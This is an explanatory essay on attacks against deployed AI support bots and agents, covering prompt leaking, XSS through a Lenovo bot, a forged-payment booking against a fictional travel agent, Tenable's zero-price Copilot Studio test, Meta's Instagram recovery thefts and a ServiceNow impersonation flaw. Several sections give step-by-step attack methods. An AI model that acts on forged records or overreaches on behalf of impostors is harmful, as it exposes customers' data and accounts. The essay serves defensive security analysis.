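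On that basis, D'Angelo argued that getting past the guardrail of a help bot without tools only lets a visitor steer the model with different text, which is how language models behave anyway. He thought the leaked system prompt hardly mattered, since Anthropic and xAI publish the prompts of some of their products. He accepted that the HTML flaw was a real bug, but considered it minor as long as it affected only the person exploiting it. The unverified identifiers might have led to something worse, but Donald hadn't shown that they did. D'Angelo still thought the recommended fixes were sound engineering.

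He is right about system prompts that contain only instructions, if only because operators can't keep them secret. For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried known extraction prompts on 1,200 applications from six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They obtained the system prompts of 1,064 applications (89%), even though about half of those prompts included an instruction not to reveal them. *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, which Akdag presented at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes an authorised test in which an anonymous visitor using only a browser extracted a live support bot's full prompt and the definitions of its internal tools.

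A leak is more serious if the developer has put a secret in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found credentials or other access secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a paid mapping service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. By D'Angelo's standard that is a vulnerability, and the fix is to move the key out of the prompt. About 5% of the leaked prompts described the application's workflows, including how it called its tools. Such a description does no harm by itself, but it helps an attacker plan an attack on the tools.

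D'Angelo's verdict on Eurostar also seems right for the bot that Donald tested. But Donald was more worried about what would happen once such a bot could access personal data or account details, and operators of plugin-based chatbots have been quick to add tools. The most popular plugin that Kaya and colleagues studied introduced tools in February 2025, and by April they had found 144 chatbots using them. Of these, 42 had tools built by the website's own developers, and leaked descriptions suggested functions such as order lookup and password recovery. The plugin's makers had fixed its history flaw two months before they added tools, but most of the other plugins with the flaw were still unfixed when the study came out.

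### Lenovo's Lena and the support agent's browser

Lenovo's customer-service bot, Lena, had the same HTML flaw as Eurostar's, but people other than the user opened Lena's conversations. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how its researchers exploited the flaw with a single message of about 400 characters and no forged history.

The message began with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications, then asked for the answer in HTML that included a specified piece of code. Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, complied. When a browser displayed the reply, the code sent the browser's session cookies to a server the researchers controlled. A session cookie is a token that a website gives a browser after login, and whoever holds it can usually continue the session without a password.

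In the visitor's own browser this was self-XSS, as at Eurostar. But Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history, and the visitor could then ask for a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the code would run again in the agent's browser, which was logged in to Lenovo's support system. According to Cybernews, an attacker with the agent's cookie could log in as that agent and might read other customers' current and past chats.

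Cybernews also suggests that an attacker might have been able to run system commands or install a backdoor on Lenovo's machines. The researchers did not attempt either, and stealing a cookie doesn't show that either was possible. Lenovo confirmed the cross-site scripting flaw and said it had fixed it without putting customers at risk.

Lena's flaw would count as a vulnerability under D'Angelo's definition because a stranger's code could reach an employee's session. He had said that Eurostar's HTML bug could become serious if, for example, support staff read the chats. Most companies with a support bot also have staff who take over when it fails, so an operator has little reason to assume that only the visitor will see the bot's replies.

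The missing check was output escaping, an ordinary web-security measure that converts the characters marking HTML code into harmless text, so the browser displays the code instead of running it. It works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text, so it doesn't depend on recognising a malicious prompt. Eurostar and Lenovo both wanted their bots to send formatted answers, and they could still have allowed a short list of safe elements, such as links to their own help pages.

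### Varda and the payment that never happened

Neither bot is known to have carried out a false transaction. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, July 2026) demonstrates how forged history could lead to one. In it, an attacker gets Varda, a fictional AI travel agent, to confirm a flight booking without payment. Amit describes one successful booking and gives no success rate, and the demonstration is not evidence that anyone has done this to a real airline. The article recommends Firewall for AI, a product sold by Amit's employer, Akamai, as a defence against this kind of attack.

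Varda has a main agent that handles the chat and two helpers, one that researches trips on the web and one that looks up company policies. It also has tools for flights, payments and email. In a normal booking, Varda searches for flights and the customer picks one. Varda then calls the payment tool, which charges the card and returns a transaction ID. Varda passes this ID to the booking tool, which issues the ticket.

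To get a ticket without the payment, the attacker had to learn four things:

1. **The rule to satisfy.** By asking Varda what has to happen before it confirms a booking, and noting how it words its refusals, the attacker works out that it must not confirm one without a successful payment on record.
2. **What the booking tool needs.** It requires a transaction ID and an offer ID, which identifies a particular flight at a particular price.
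3. **What a payment record looks like.** The attacker makes one legitimate booking, with a real card or a test card, and asks Varda to show the payment tool's output. The record includes the amount, the transaction ID and a status of "approved".
4. **How long an offer lasts.** Offer IDs expire, so the attacker has to search for the flight, forge the payment and book within one session.

Most of this was not secret. Anyone could guess that a travel company wants payment before it issues a ticket, and Varda revealed the offer ID when asked because its designers had kept it off the screen but had not treated it as sensitive. Keeping the system prompt secret would have slowed the attacker only slightly, if at all.

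The attacker then searches for a flight, which costs $602.24, and types into the chat a copy of a payment record with that amount and an invented transaction ID. The attacker adds below it a message in Varda's style that acknowledges the payment and says the booking will follow. The attacker then asks for the ticket and gives a passenger's name, and Varda calls the booking tool.

Signed messages or a transcript stored on the server would not have prevented this. Donald had to edit the data his browser sent, but Varda's attacker simply typed the forged record into the chat window. The server could have stored the conversation accurately, with the forged record correctly labelled as the visitor's message.

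The label doesn't help much if it has little effect on the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whose words the model takes a passage to be. The researchers labelled a whole conversation as the user's, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being the user's text. In a separate experiment, models answered harmful requests 61% of the time when given forged reasoning, and 10% of the time when the researchers reworded the same arguments without the style of model reasoning.

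Ye and colleagues did not test forged payment records, so their results support Amit's demonstration only indirectly. But they offer a plausible reason why the attacker copied the record's format exactly and imitated Varda's writing style. Varda also followed its instructions. Its system prompt told it to confirm a booking only if there was a successful payment on record, and the conversation contained what looked like one, so repeating the rule in stronger words would not have helped.

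That left the booking service, which received a valid offer ID and a correctly formatted transaction ID but could not check whether the payment existed. Its designers had assumed the agent would check, so the service issued the ticket.

The booking service can stop this by checking the payments database before it issues a ticket. Amit recommends this as a case of the wider rule that every service should verify its own inputs. Checking that the transaction exists isn't enough, because the attacker already has a genuine transaction ID from the legitimate booking in step 3 and could reuse it. The service also has to confirm that the payment succeeded, matches the price of this flight, and hasn't already been used for another ticket.

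Akamai's firewall might have detected the attacker earlier, while they were still asking about tools and payment records. But it would have to identify each new forgery, whereas the lookup rejects an invented transaction ID however convincing the conversation is.

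## Tools that allow too much: Tenable's travel agent and the zero-dollar trip

Varda's attacker had to fake a payment record before the agent would issue a ticket. In December 2025 the security company Tenable demonstrated a more direct way to get a free trip. Its researchers built a travel agent that could edit reservations and got it to change the price of a trip to zero.

### An agent built without code

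Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes the test. Copilot Studio lets employees who can't program build an agent and connect it to company data through ready-made actions. Tenable's agent kept its reservations in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and lists within an organisation. It had three actions for working with them:

- "create item" adds a reservation;
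- "get item" fetches a reservation by its number, so that the agent can send the customer a summary;
- "update item" changes a reservation, for instance to move the dates or add a guest.

The agent also had a knowledge base with the prices of extras such as a spa day or a private tour. The researchers filled the reservation list with invented customers, whose records included names, contact details and credit card information, according to SecurityBrief.

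Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* reports that the agent's written rules required it to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything. But none of the actions Tenable lists let it do so, for example by emailing a one-time code or looking up a login. At best, it could ask the customer questions and compare the answers with a reservation it had already fetched.

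### Three requests

The researchers first asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused to say. They then reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed every action it could take, with a description of each. Akamai compares this step to the probing before an SQL injection, when the attacker works out which database is running and how its queries are built. Tenable's researchers now knew that the agent could change reservations as well as read them.

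Next they asked in plain words for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned all three with the customers' card details. Tenable had tried to prevent this by giving the agent the "get item" action instead of "get items", which fetches many records at once, but the agent called "get item" three times.

Tenable's conclusion that "get item" does more than its name suggests is a little unfair. According to Microsoft's *SharePoint* documentation, the action fetches a single item by its ID, and each of the three calls did that. The designers had limited the number of records a call could return, but they also needed to restrict whose records a customer could see. Returning reservation 24 alone would have been a breach if it belonged to someone else. The only relevant limit in the documentation is 600 calls a minute for each connection, which would allow 36,000 reservations an hour, though the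 model would probably be slower.

For the third result, the researchers used a prompt injection to make the agent change the price of their own reservation from $1,000 to $0. Tenable had included the update action so that customers could change details such as dates and guest numbers, but the permission to edit a reservation also covered its price.

Tenable says its researchers got the card details with a straightforward request, which contained no injection for a filter to detect. In its headline, however, Tenable attributes both the leaked cards and the free trip to prompt injection, and Ynetnews calls the attack a jailbreak.

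### Any record whose number you know

The cards leaked because of missing object-level authorization, a flaw much older than language models. An "object" is a stored record, such as a booking or an invoice. The server fetches the record that matches the number in the request without checking whether the person asking is allowed to see it.

On an ordinary booking site with no model, a guest logs in and her browser requests booking 24, which is hers, from the API. She uses a web-testing tool to change the 24 to 25 and sends the request again. The server checks that she is logged in and that booking 25 exists, then returns a stranger's booking. It should also have checked that booking 25 belonged to her.

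*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and their Australian counterpart, calls this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Among the large cases it lists, a US financial company exposed more than 800 million files in 2019, including bank statements and mortgage documents, and in 2012 someone took the personal data of over 100,000 mobile device owners from an American telecoms company's public website. The flaw ranks first in OWASP's 2023 list of API security risks.

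CISA gives two reasons why the flaw causes so many breaches. Developers can't fix it by installing a standard library, because each application has its own rules about who may see what. And attackers can use automated tools to find it and exploit it at scale.

CISA mainly recommends checking authorization on every request that reads, changes or deletes sensitive data. It also recommends replacing guessable numbers with long random ones, which would have made it impractical to ask for reservations "23 to 25". But a stranger could still read a random number off a discarded boarding pass, and CISA warns developers not to treat random identifiers as a security control.

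Requiring a login does not fix the flaw either. Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes a test of a chat application that required a login, filtered inputs and had a system prompt telling the model to protect sensitive information. Each request carried an account number, which the server accepted without checking that it belonged to the user. Praetorian's testers tried the numbers 1 to 57 and asked the assistant to summarise its earlier conversations, repeating the request five times for each number because the model's answers varied. They received summaries of many other users' chats, some including names. The assistant refused direct requests for the history but complied when the testers presented the task as an analysis. Better filters might have caught that wording, but the server would still have loaded the wrong person's conversations.

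Other testers report the same pattern. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx write that the most severe flaws in companies' AI assistants are often in the infrastructure around the model.

### Fields the customer should never set

The zero-dollar trip comes from a different flaw, called mass assignment, which lets a caller set fields that the developer never meant to expose. OWASP's *Mass Assignment Cheat Sheet* explains that many web frameworks can copy the fields in a request straight into a stored record, which saves the developer from handling each one separately. Suppose a form asks for a username, a password and an email address, but the stored record also has a field that marks administrators. A visitor can add that field to the request and become an administrator. In 2012 a GitHub user exploited this flaw to add his own access key to any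 organisation on the site, which would have let him change its code.

Snyk, a security company, teaches the flaw with a fictitious holiday-rental firm whose API closely resembles Tenable's agent. Even without a language model to manipulate, a guest can send a new total price because the part of the API that updates bookings doesn't restrict which fields a caller may change.

Snyk's example also has the reverse problem, because a request for a booking's details returns internal notes and a payment token. OWASP listed these as two separate risks until 2023. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes its reason for merging them, that both result from failing to check authorization for individual fields. Tenable's agent had both problems. Checking who owned reservation 24 would have kept strangers out, but the owner would still have received card details that the agent had no good reason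 to put in a chat window.

The usual fix for mass assignment is an allow-list, which names the fields a caller may change and ignores or rejects the rest. For Tenable's agent, this would mean an update tool that accepts a reservation number, new dates and a number of guests, but has no parameter for the price. New dates can legitimately change what a trip costs, so the software behind the tool would have to calculate the new price. This is much stronger than telling the model never to alter prices, because even an attacker who completely controls the model can't set a price through the tool.

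Tenable similarly advises operators to limit an agent's updates to particular fields, even if that means splitting up the data. Operators could then keep the card details in a separate list that the agent can't access.

Microsoft's own access settings would have been less useful here. Microsoft warns builders who run an agent's tools on their own credentials, and it lets administrators forbid the practice. Tenable doesn't mention which setting its agent used. If the tools had run on the user's credentials, a member of the public without access to the company's SharePoint could not have read other people's reservations, but could not have made one either. An operator who wants to serve the public this way therefore needs a separate check on records and fields.

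### What the model contributes

To exploit these flaws in an ordinary API, an attacker has to find the API, learn the names of its operations and fields, and write valid requests. Tenable's researchers only had to describe the result they wanted. The model chose the action, filled in the fields and repeated the call as often as necessary.

Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* calls the agent "the glue" that turns text into actions on a company's systems. It notes that bugs may go unexploited in those systems for years until an agent makes them reachable. Tenable's reservation list is similar. A company might reasonably let a few trusted employees edit every field of an internal list, but the same permission becomes dangerous once customers can use it through an agent.

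The model also combines actions in ways the designer did not plan for. "Get item" looked safe to Tenable's designers because they pictured one call at a time, but the researchers made three calls in a row and got what "get items" would have returned. An attacker could probably have used the update action to change strangers' trips one after another, although Tenable's researchers reported changing only their own. Reviewing each tool separately will miss such combinations, and an agent with twenty tools has too many combinations to test one by one.

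Server-side checks on records and fields cover these combinations too. No sequence of permitted calls can then reach a stranger's booking or set a price, so the operator doesn't have to predict what the model will try. (A customer could still make too many permitted calls, which needs a separate limit.)

The model itself offers some resistance. Tenable's agent refused the first request for its list of tools, whereas a flawed API would answer every time. Tenable gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how much this resistance helps. A newer model might well refuse to set a price to zero, but it would have less reason to refuse the request for three reservations, because a customer with three trips might ask for the same thing.

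Attacks through an agent may also be harder to spot. CISA advises companies to set up alerts for tampering, and notes that guessing record numbers tends to trigger "not found" and "forbidden" errors. Tenable's agent had permission to read every reservation, so a thief who asked for existing ones would have triggered neither error. The operator would have to notice in its tool-call logs that one conversation had opened several customers' records.

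### A test target and a live retailer

Tenable's researchers built the agent, chose its permissions and filled it with fake data, and Tenable sells a product for finding this kind of exposure. The free trip was just a price set to zero in a test list. A real travel company might have charged the card through a separate system, or noticed the missing money when it had to pay the hotel. It might also have kept the card numbers with a payment processor instead of beside the travel dates.

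The test therefore shows what an inexperienced builder could do with Copilot Studio, but not how many builders have done it. Ynetnews overstates the result by calling it a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's platform. The actions worked as Microsoft documents them, and the fault lay in giving a customer-facing agent all of them without further checks.

Evidence from a live system came in July 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) covers a report by Rein Security, which sells protection for AI agents, on a five-stage attack against an unnamed major retailer's shopping assistant. The assistant's search field had weaker filtering than its chat window, and the assistant disclosed details of its tools, as Tenable's agent had. Rein also claims to have achieved code execution, which means making a system run an attacker's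 commands. Rein did not access other users' data.

Code execution would be more serious than anything in Tenable's test if the commands ran on a server with access to customers' orders, because an attacker there could bypass the tools and their restrictions. The same flaw might do little harm in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. Outsiders can't easily check the claim while the retailer is anonymous. There is a good reason for the anonymity, since the flaws were still unfixed on 16 July. But Rein also had a commercial interest in the publicity, having raised $25 million in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*).

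Rein's report is better evidence than Tenable's that a large company's public assistant can have serious weaknesses, but weaker evidence about the two flaws in Tenable's agent. Rein accessed no other shopper's data, so its report doesn't establish whether the retailer's tools check who owns an order. If they do, the same check covers requests from both the search field and the chat window, whereas the retailer has to maintain filters separately for each.

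## Meta's support assistant and the stolen Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, attackers used an AI account recovery tool from Meta to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta counted 20,225 accounts that they may have entered, which makes this the largest known case of its kind. Account recovery can't require users to log in first, as a shop can before its assistant accesses an order, because it serves people who can't log in after forgetting a password, losing a phone or being hacked.

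### Recovery without a login

When a website can't use a password to verify a visitor, it usually sends a link or one-time code to an email address or phone number already on file. The visitor gives only a username and can't choose where the message goes.

This doesn't help people who have also lost access to their mailbox, such as someone who signed up years ago with a university address, or people whose address on file has already been replaced by a hacker. In those cases someone has to weigh other evidence, and at Instagram this could mean weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes.

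In December 2025 Meta admitted that its support had not always met expectations and announced improvements. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the company's systems had become better at recognising a person's usual device and familiar locations, and that people could also record a selfie video to prove their identity. Meta said the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. It was also testing an AI support assistant on Facebook.

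Meta (2026) launched the assistant more widely in March. It could answer questions, usually in under five seconds, and carry out some requests itself, including password resets. Meta had also begun to offer it to people who could not log in, "starting with select cases in the US and Canada". Their sessions were all anonymous, and they wanted the assistant to make changes to an account that they could not yet prove was theirs.

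### The attack, step by step

The attackers published videos of their method on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security describes one of them, and Schneier quotes a press account of another. Together they give this sequence:

1. The attacker connects through a VPN, so as to appear to be in or near the target's home town.
2. The attacker requests a password reset for the target's account and chooses to chat with the AI assistant.
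3. In the chat, the attacker asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker copies the code into the chat.
5. A "Reset Password" button appears. The attacker sets a new password and logs in.

The system did not check between steps 3 and 4 that the submitted email address belonged to the account. Meta explains in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, that the system should have rejected an unknown address but instead sent it a password reset link. The videos show a code rather than a link, but either way the message went to the attacker's mailbox.

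The code in step 4 proves only that the person in the chat can read email sent to the address they just gave. This check is useful when a logged-in customer registers a new address, because it catches typing errors. In account recovery, it does not authenticate the person as the owner of the Instagram account. Salesforce's example agent instead sends its code to the address already in the customer's record.

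Location seems to have been the only obstacle. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that the chatbot apparently relied on the account holder's location before it would help. Schneier quotes a slightly different explanation, that the attackers used a VPN to avoid triggering Instagram's automatic protections. Meta's letter doesn't mention location. A login from an unexpected country is a reasonable warning sign, but a matching location is very weak evidence of identity, because many people mention their home town on their profile and anyone can rent a VPN connection in a large city.

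Meta's March announcement also described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover by detecting a combination of access from a new location, a changed password and profile edits. Many of the Instagram thefts must have followed nearly the same pattern, but the VPN disguised the new location, and the password change may have looked legitimate because it came through Meta's own recovery tool. Meta hasn't said whether the system was monitoring these accounts.

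### Defaced pages and short names

The thefts became widely known on the last weekend of May, when the Obama White House's Instagram account, which had not posted since 2017, began posting attacks on President Trump and claims that the White House was under Shiite control. The attackers also posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, also listed the cosmetics chain Sephora among the victims.

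The Obama account may not have been hacked this way. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report based on internal Meta documents, has the best evidence on individual victims. It opens with the Obama account, but the victims it names when citing the documents are the Space Force official and SimpliSafe, a home security company.

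Most of the thieves' profit probably came from less famous accounts. Instagram's earliest users took the shortest and plainest usernames, such as first names and names of countries, and a grey market trades in these "OG handles" almost as collectibles. The group behind one of the Telegram videos claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. The group had names to sell and so a reason to exaggerate, but the trade was real, since Isaac and Tan found that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken over and changed.

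Thieves had long stolen such names by methods that took more work per victim. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) lists phishing the owner, taking over the owner's phone number and bribing insiders at telecom companies. Bribery also involves an accomplice who may be caught. With Meta's tool, a thief needed a username, a VPN and a spare email address.

### How many accounts, and for how long

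Meta dates the attacks from 17 April to 31 May 2026. The total of 20,225 accounts averages about 450 a day over those 45 days, but the rate probably rose sharply towards the end, once instructions were circulating. Engadget cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March. If so, either Meta's starting date is too late or people discussed the flaw for weeks before anyone used it.

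The figure of 20,225 comes from the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta counted users without two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone) whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of these people may have reset their own passwords. Isaac and Tan's larger figure, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, includes about 14,000 that nobody is thought to have entered. Many of these may have had two-factor authentication, though the newspaper does not say so.

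Only 30 of the affected users lived in Maine and 37 in Nebraska. The two states have about 1% of the US population, so the same rate nationwide would mean fewer than 7,000 affected users. This is a rough estimate from two small states, but it suggests that most victims lived abroad, even though Meta had announced recovery by chat only for some cases in the United States and Canada. Either Meta had extended the tool to more countries by then or the VPNs also got around that limit.

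An intruder could read the victim's direct messages and see their email address, phone number and date of birth. Meta warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that intruders might also have had access to connected Facebook and Threads accounts. It could not tell what the intruders had looked at.

Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, the same day word of it began to spread on several Telegram channels. The timing suggests that the company learned of the attacks from the publicity rather than its own monitoring, though it hasn't said how it found out. Each reset would have looked like a successful recovery, so the thefts might have improved any metric that counted recovered accounts.

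### Was the chatbot tricked?

Most press accounts say hackers deceived the chatbot. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* says they "repeatedly tricked" it into giving them control. Meta blames a different part of the system in its Maine breach notice, which the same article quotes and which uses the same wording as the Nebraska letter. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," Meta wrote, but the system did not compare the email addresses because of "a bug in a separate code path". Meta spokesman Andy Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

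On the evidence so far, Meta is mostly right about this. The attack would count as direct prompt injection only if the model had departed from its operator's instructions, and nobody has shown that it did. The tool was meant to let locked-out people ask for a reset message by email, and the attackers asked for one. They lied about owning the account, but they didn't disguise the request as a system message, forge a conversation or argue the model out of a rule. They used the VPN to get past the location check, not to deceive the model.

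An ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse. If a form took a username and sent a reset link to whatever email address the visitor typed, anyone could have stolen accounts without having to trick it. Meta's tool was a confused deputy with permission to reset almost any password. Exploiting it took no clever wording, and neither did getting card details out of Tenable's travel agent.

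This conclusion could partly change, because Meta hasn't published the assistant's system prompt. If the prompt included an instruction to refuse addresses that were not on file, and the attackers' phrasing got around it, there was an injection as well as a bug. The bug would still have mattered more, because a server-side check against the addresses on file would have stopped the message regardless of the model's output.

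Meta's explanation is nonetheless generous to Meta. "Functioned as intended" can only describe the chat component, since the company can't have intended the whole system to reset passwords for strangers. Meta also built the separate code path and the connection between the two. Instagram's older recovery pages presumably do compare addresses, since otherwise thieves would have exploited them widely years ago. If the chat reached the reset function by a new route, as the phrase "separate code path" suggests, the comparison may never have run on that route. This is a common risk when a company adds a new front end to an old system.

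Bruce Schneier expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but he thinks many others remain and nobody can block them as a class. He also thinks language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion.

Schneier and Goldin's argument holds if the model decides who gets an account back. It is much weaker if the model only collects a username and other software sends the code to the address on file, because persuading the model could then at most cause an unwanted email to the real owner. But when people no longer have access to that address, someone or something has to judge their evidence that they own the account. A language model doing this would be open to the persuasion Schneier and Goldin have in mind, and to other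 ways of impersonating the account holder. Nothing in the record suggests that Meta's assistant was judging evidence when it sent the codes.

The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller before changing the address. That may be right, but people who trade in stolen usernames have bribed and deceived telecom employees for years. A person would at least have been slower, and might have alerted a supervisor after dozens of requests to move three-letter usernames to new email addresses. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) makes the related point that an automated process repeats the same mistake around the clock.

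An injection filter would have found little to flag in these conversations, because honest customers with a new email address send much the same message. A more capable model would have followed the same procedure and got the same result.

### Whether two-factor authentication protected people

Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, published in the first days of the affair, reports that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication and warns that no setting could keep an account safe. Its main source is Jane Manchun Wong, who is well known for investigating unreleased app features. She said a thief had taken one of her accounts, which had a four-letter username, even though two-factor authentication was on. CPO Magazine also mentions victims who said the chatbot had bypassed two-factor authentication.

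Meta told the state authorities the opposite, that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. The 20,225 figure can't confirm this, because Meta excluded accounts with two-factor authentication from the start. The hackers who released the video provided better support for Meta's claim. They said their method had failed on every account with two-factor authentication, and they had no obvious reason to play down their exploit.

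Most of the conflict disappears once password resets are distinguished from logins. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to explain that attackers requested resets for accounts with two-factor authentication but did not get into them. The owner of such an account might receive alarming emails or find that the old password no longer worked, and could easily conclude that someone had broken in. Wong also reported that her main account's password had changed without her knowledge, which fits this explanation.

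The loss of her four-letter account doesn't fit Meta's statement. A thief might have taken that one another way, such as by hijacking the phone number that received the codes, and short names attract thieves who know how to do that. Meta's statement may also have exceptions. But two-factor authentication seems to have worked for nearly everyone, and according to Krebs on Security, even codes sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. It worked because it was a separate check at login, which the recovery tool did not switch off.

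### What "fixed" meant

On Monday 1 June, Stone announced that the issue was resolved. On Tuesday, more people reported losing their accounts, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that the method still worked and offered more handles for sale. According to Android Authority, users of another channel said that Meta had only hidden the "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the assistant behind it.

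According to Meta's letters, the company switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, which took the faulty code path out of service, and cancelled the reset links that the tool had already sent. It then put every account that might have been affected behind a security check. In its letter of 5 June, Meta still described correcting the email comparison as something it would do before relaunching the tool. Only the notice to users, dated 12 June, lists the bug as fixed. So when Stone said "fixed" on 1 June, he apparently meant that the tool was off. That is enough to stop an attack, but outsiders who noticed a missing button and no corrected check were understandably suspicious.

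The reports from Tuesday could also have arisen without a working exploit. Some owners probably noticed a theft days after it happened. Thieves kept selling usernames they had already stolen, and sellers benefit from rumours that more are coming. Meta was also sending password reset emails and asking security questions at login, which worried users could mistake for another attack. TechCrunch, which reported the new complaints, cautioned that it could not tell whether all the accounts had been taken over using the same technique.

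The attacks through this tool therefore probably ended on 31 May or very soon after, although this relies on Meta's own statement, and no outside researcher is known to have tested it. Some doubt remains because Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to pause only one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all other products and entry points running. At the same time, Meta was telling the attorneys general that it was still reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms, so it had left those processes on before it knew whether any of them had the same flaw.

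Several victims told 404 Media that they could not get their case to a human in the meantime. One user quoted by CPO Magazine had spent six hours trying and received four broken links from Meta's support AI.

### Since June 2026

Meta promised to bring the recovery tool back only after fixing the check, as SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* also reported. Meta doesn't appear to have announced a relaunch. In late November, a Meta product page still offered the assistant to logged-out users in "select cases in the U.S. and Canada", in almost the same words as in March and with no mention of the incident. The tool may have quietly returned, or the page may just be out of date.

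Meta's wider plans barely changed. In early June, days after the thefts became public, it introduced an agent that other businesses can use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to book appointments and complete transactions. In August, it extended a different AI support assistant to developers on its platform, where it handles questions about permissions and business verification, among other things (Meta, 2026).

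No regulator is publicly known to have opened a formal inquiry. The letters to Maine and Nebraska were data breach notifications and don't show that either state is investigating. According to the Maine listing, Meta did not offer the victims identity theft protection. ClassActionU, a site used to recruit people for class actions, has a page titled *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, but no lawsuit over the incident seems to have followed so far. A claimant might struggle to prove a loss because Meta can't say what the intruders read, though the owner of a valuable username that was stolen and sold would have a clearer case.

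If, as Meta described, the corrected tool compares every submitted address with those on file before starting a reset, attackers can no longer use it to steal accounts this way, but it also can't help users who have lost access to their old mailbox. They will need other proof of identity, such as a known device or the selfie video that Meta introduced in December 2025. Meta hasn't explained whether a chatbot will help judge that proof.

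## Passing for someone else: ServiceNow's Virtual Agent and tests of email and phone support

An agent that changes bookings or accounts has to match the person writing or calling with a customer record. It may rely on an email address, the number a call comes from, a one-time code or a booking reference. The software that checks this evidence can fail without any fault in the model, as happened in the Instagram thefts. An attacker who gets past the check doesn't need to manipulate the model, because the agent treats the attacker as the real customer.

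### One secret for every installation

Many large companies run their internal support on software from ServiceNow. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, lets employees order equipment or report a problem, and they can also reach it from other programs such as Slack. Aaron Costello, chief of security research at AppOmni, found that someone without an account could use the connection to these programs to act as any user whose email address they knew.

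When another program sends ServiceNow a message, ServiceNow must identify both the program and the person who wrote it. AppOmni explains that the program identifies itself with a secret that works like a password. ServiceNow can then automatically match the person to an existing account, which it calls auto-linking.

An add-on called Now Assist AI Agents introduced new connections of this kind, intended for AI agents from outside ServiceNow. They all used the same secret in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company with the add-on. They also linked accounts by email address alone. ServiceNow therefore treated a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address as coming from that administrator, and skipped the company's login page and two-factor authentication.

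By themselves, these faults would have done little damage. ServiceNow sent the replies to a preset address outside the attacker's control, so the attacker could send messages as the administrator but not read the replies. AppOmni thought the worst likely outcome was a phishing message to human support staff that appeared to come from a colleague.

The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that would start any active agent, even one that wasn't connected to a chat channel. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records of any kind, including user accounts. Posing as an administrator, Costello told this agent to create a user account and give it administrator rights. He then set the account's password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logged in.

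The agent's tool for creating records ran in "supervised" mode, in which someone has to confirm each action. Costello couldn't see the confirmation requests, but he could guess when they would come. He waited eight to ten seconds, sent a short go-ahead, and did the same for the second action. As in an anonymous session, the attacker gave the confirmations himself. A confirmation request sent to the real administrator's phone would have stopped him.

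None of this required prompt injection, because administrators are allowed to create accounts. By default, ServiceNow limits an agent to its user's rights, which is normally sound but only helps if the system has correctly identified the user.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts on 30 October and provided patches for customers who run the software themselves. It disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale and 9.8 on the older one.

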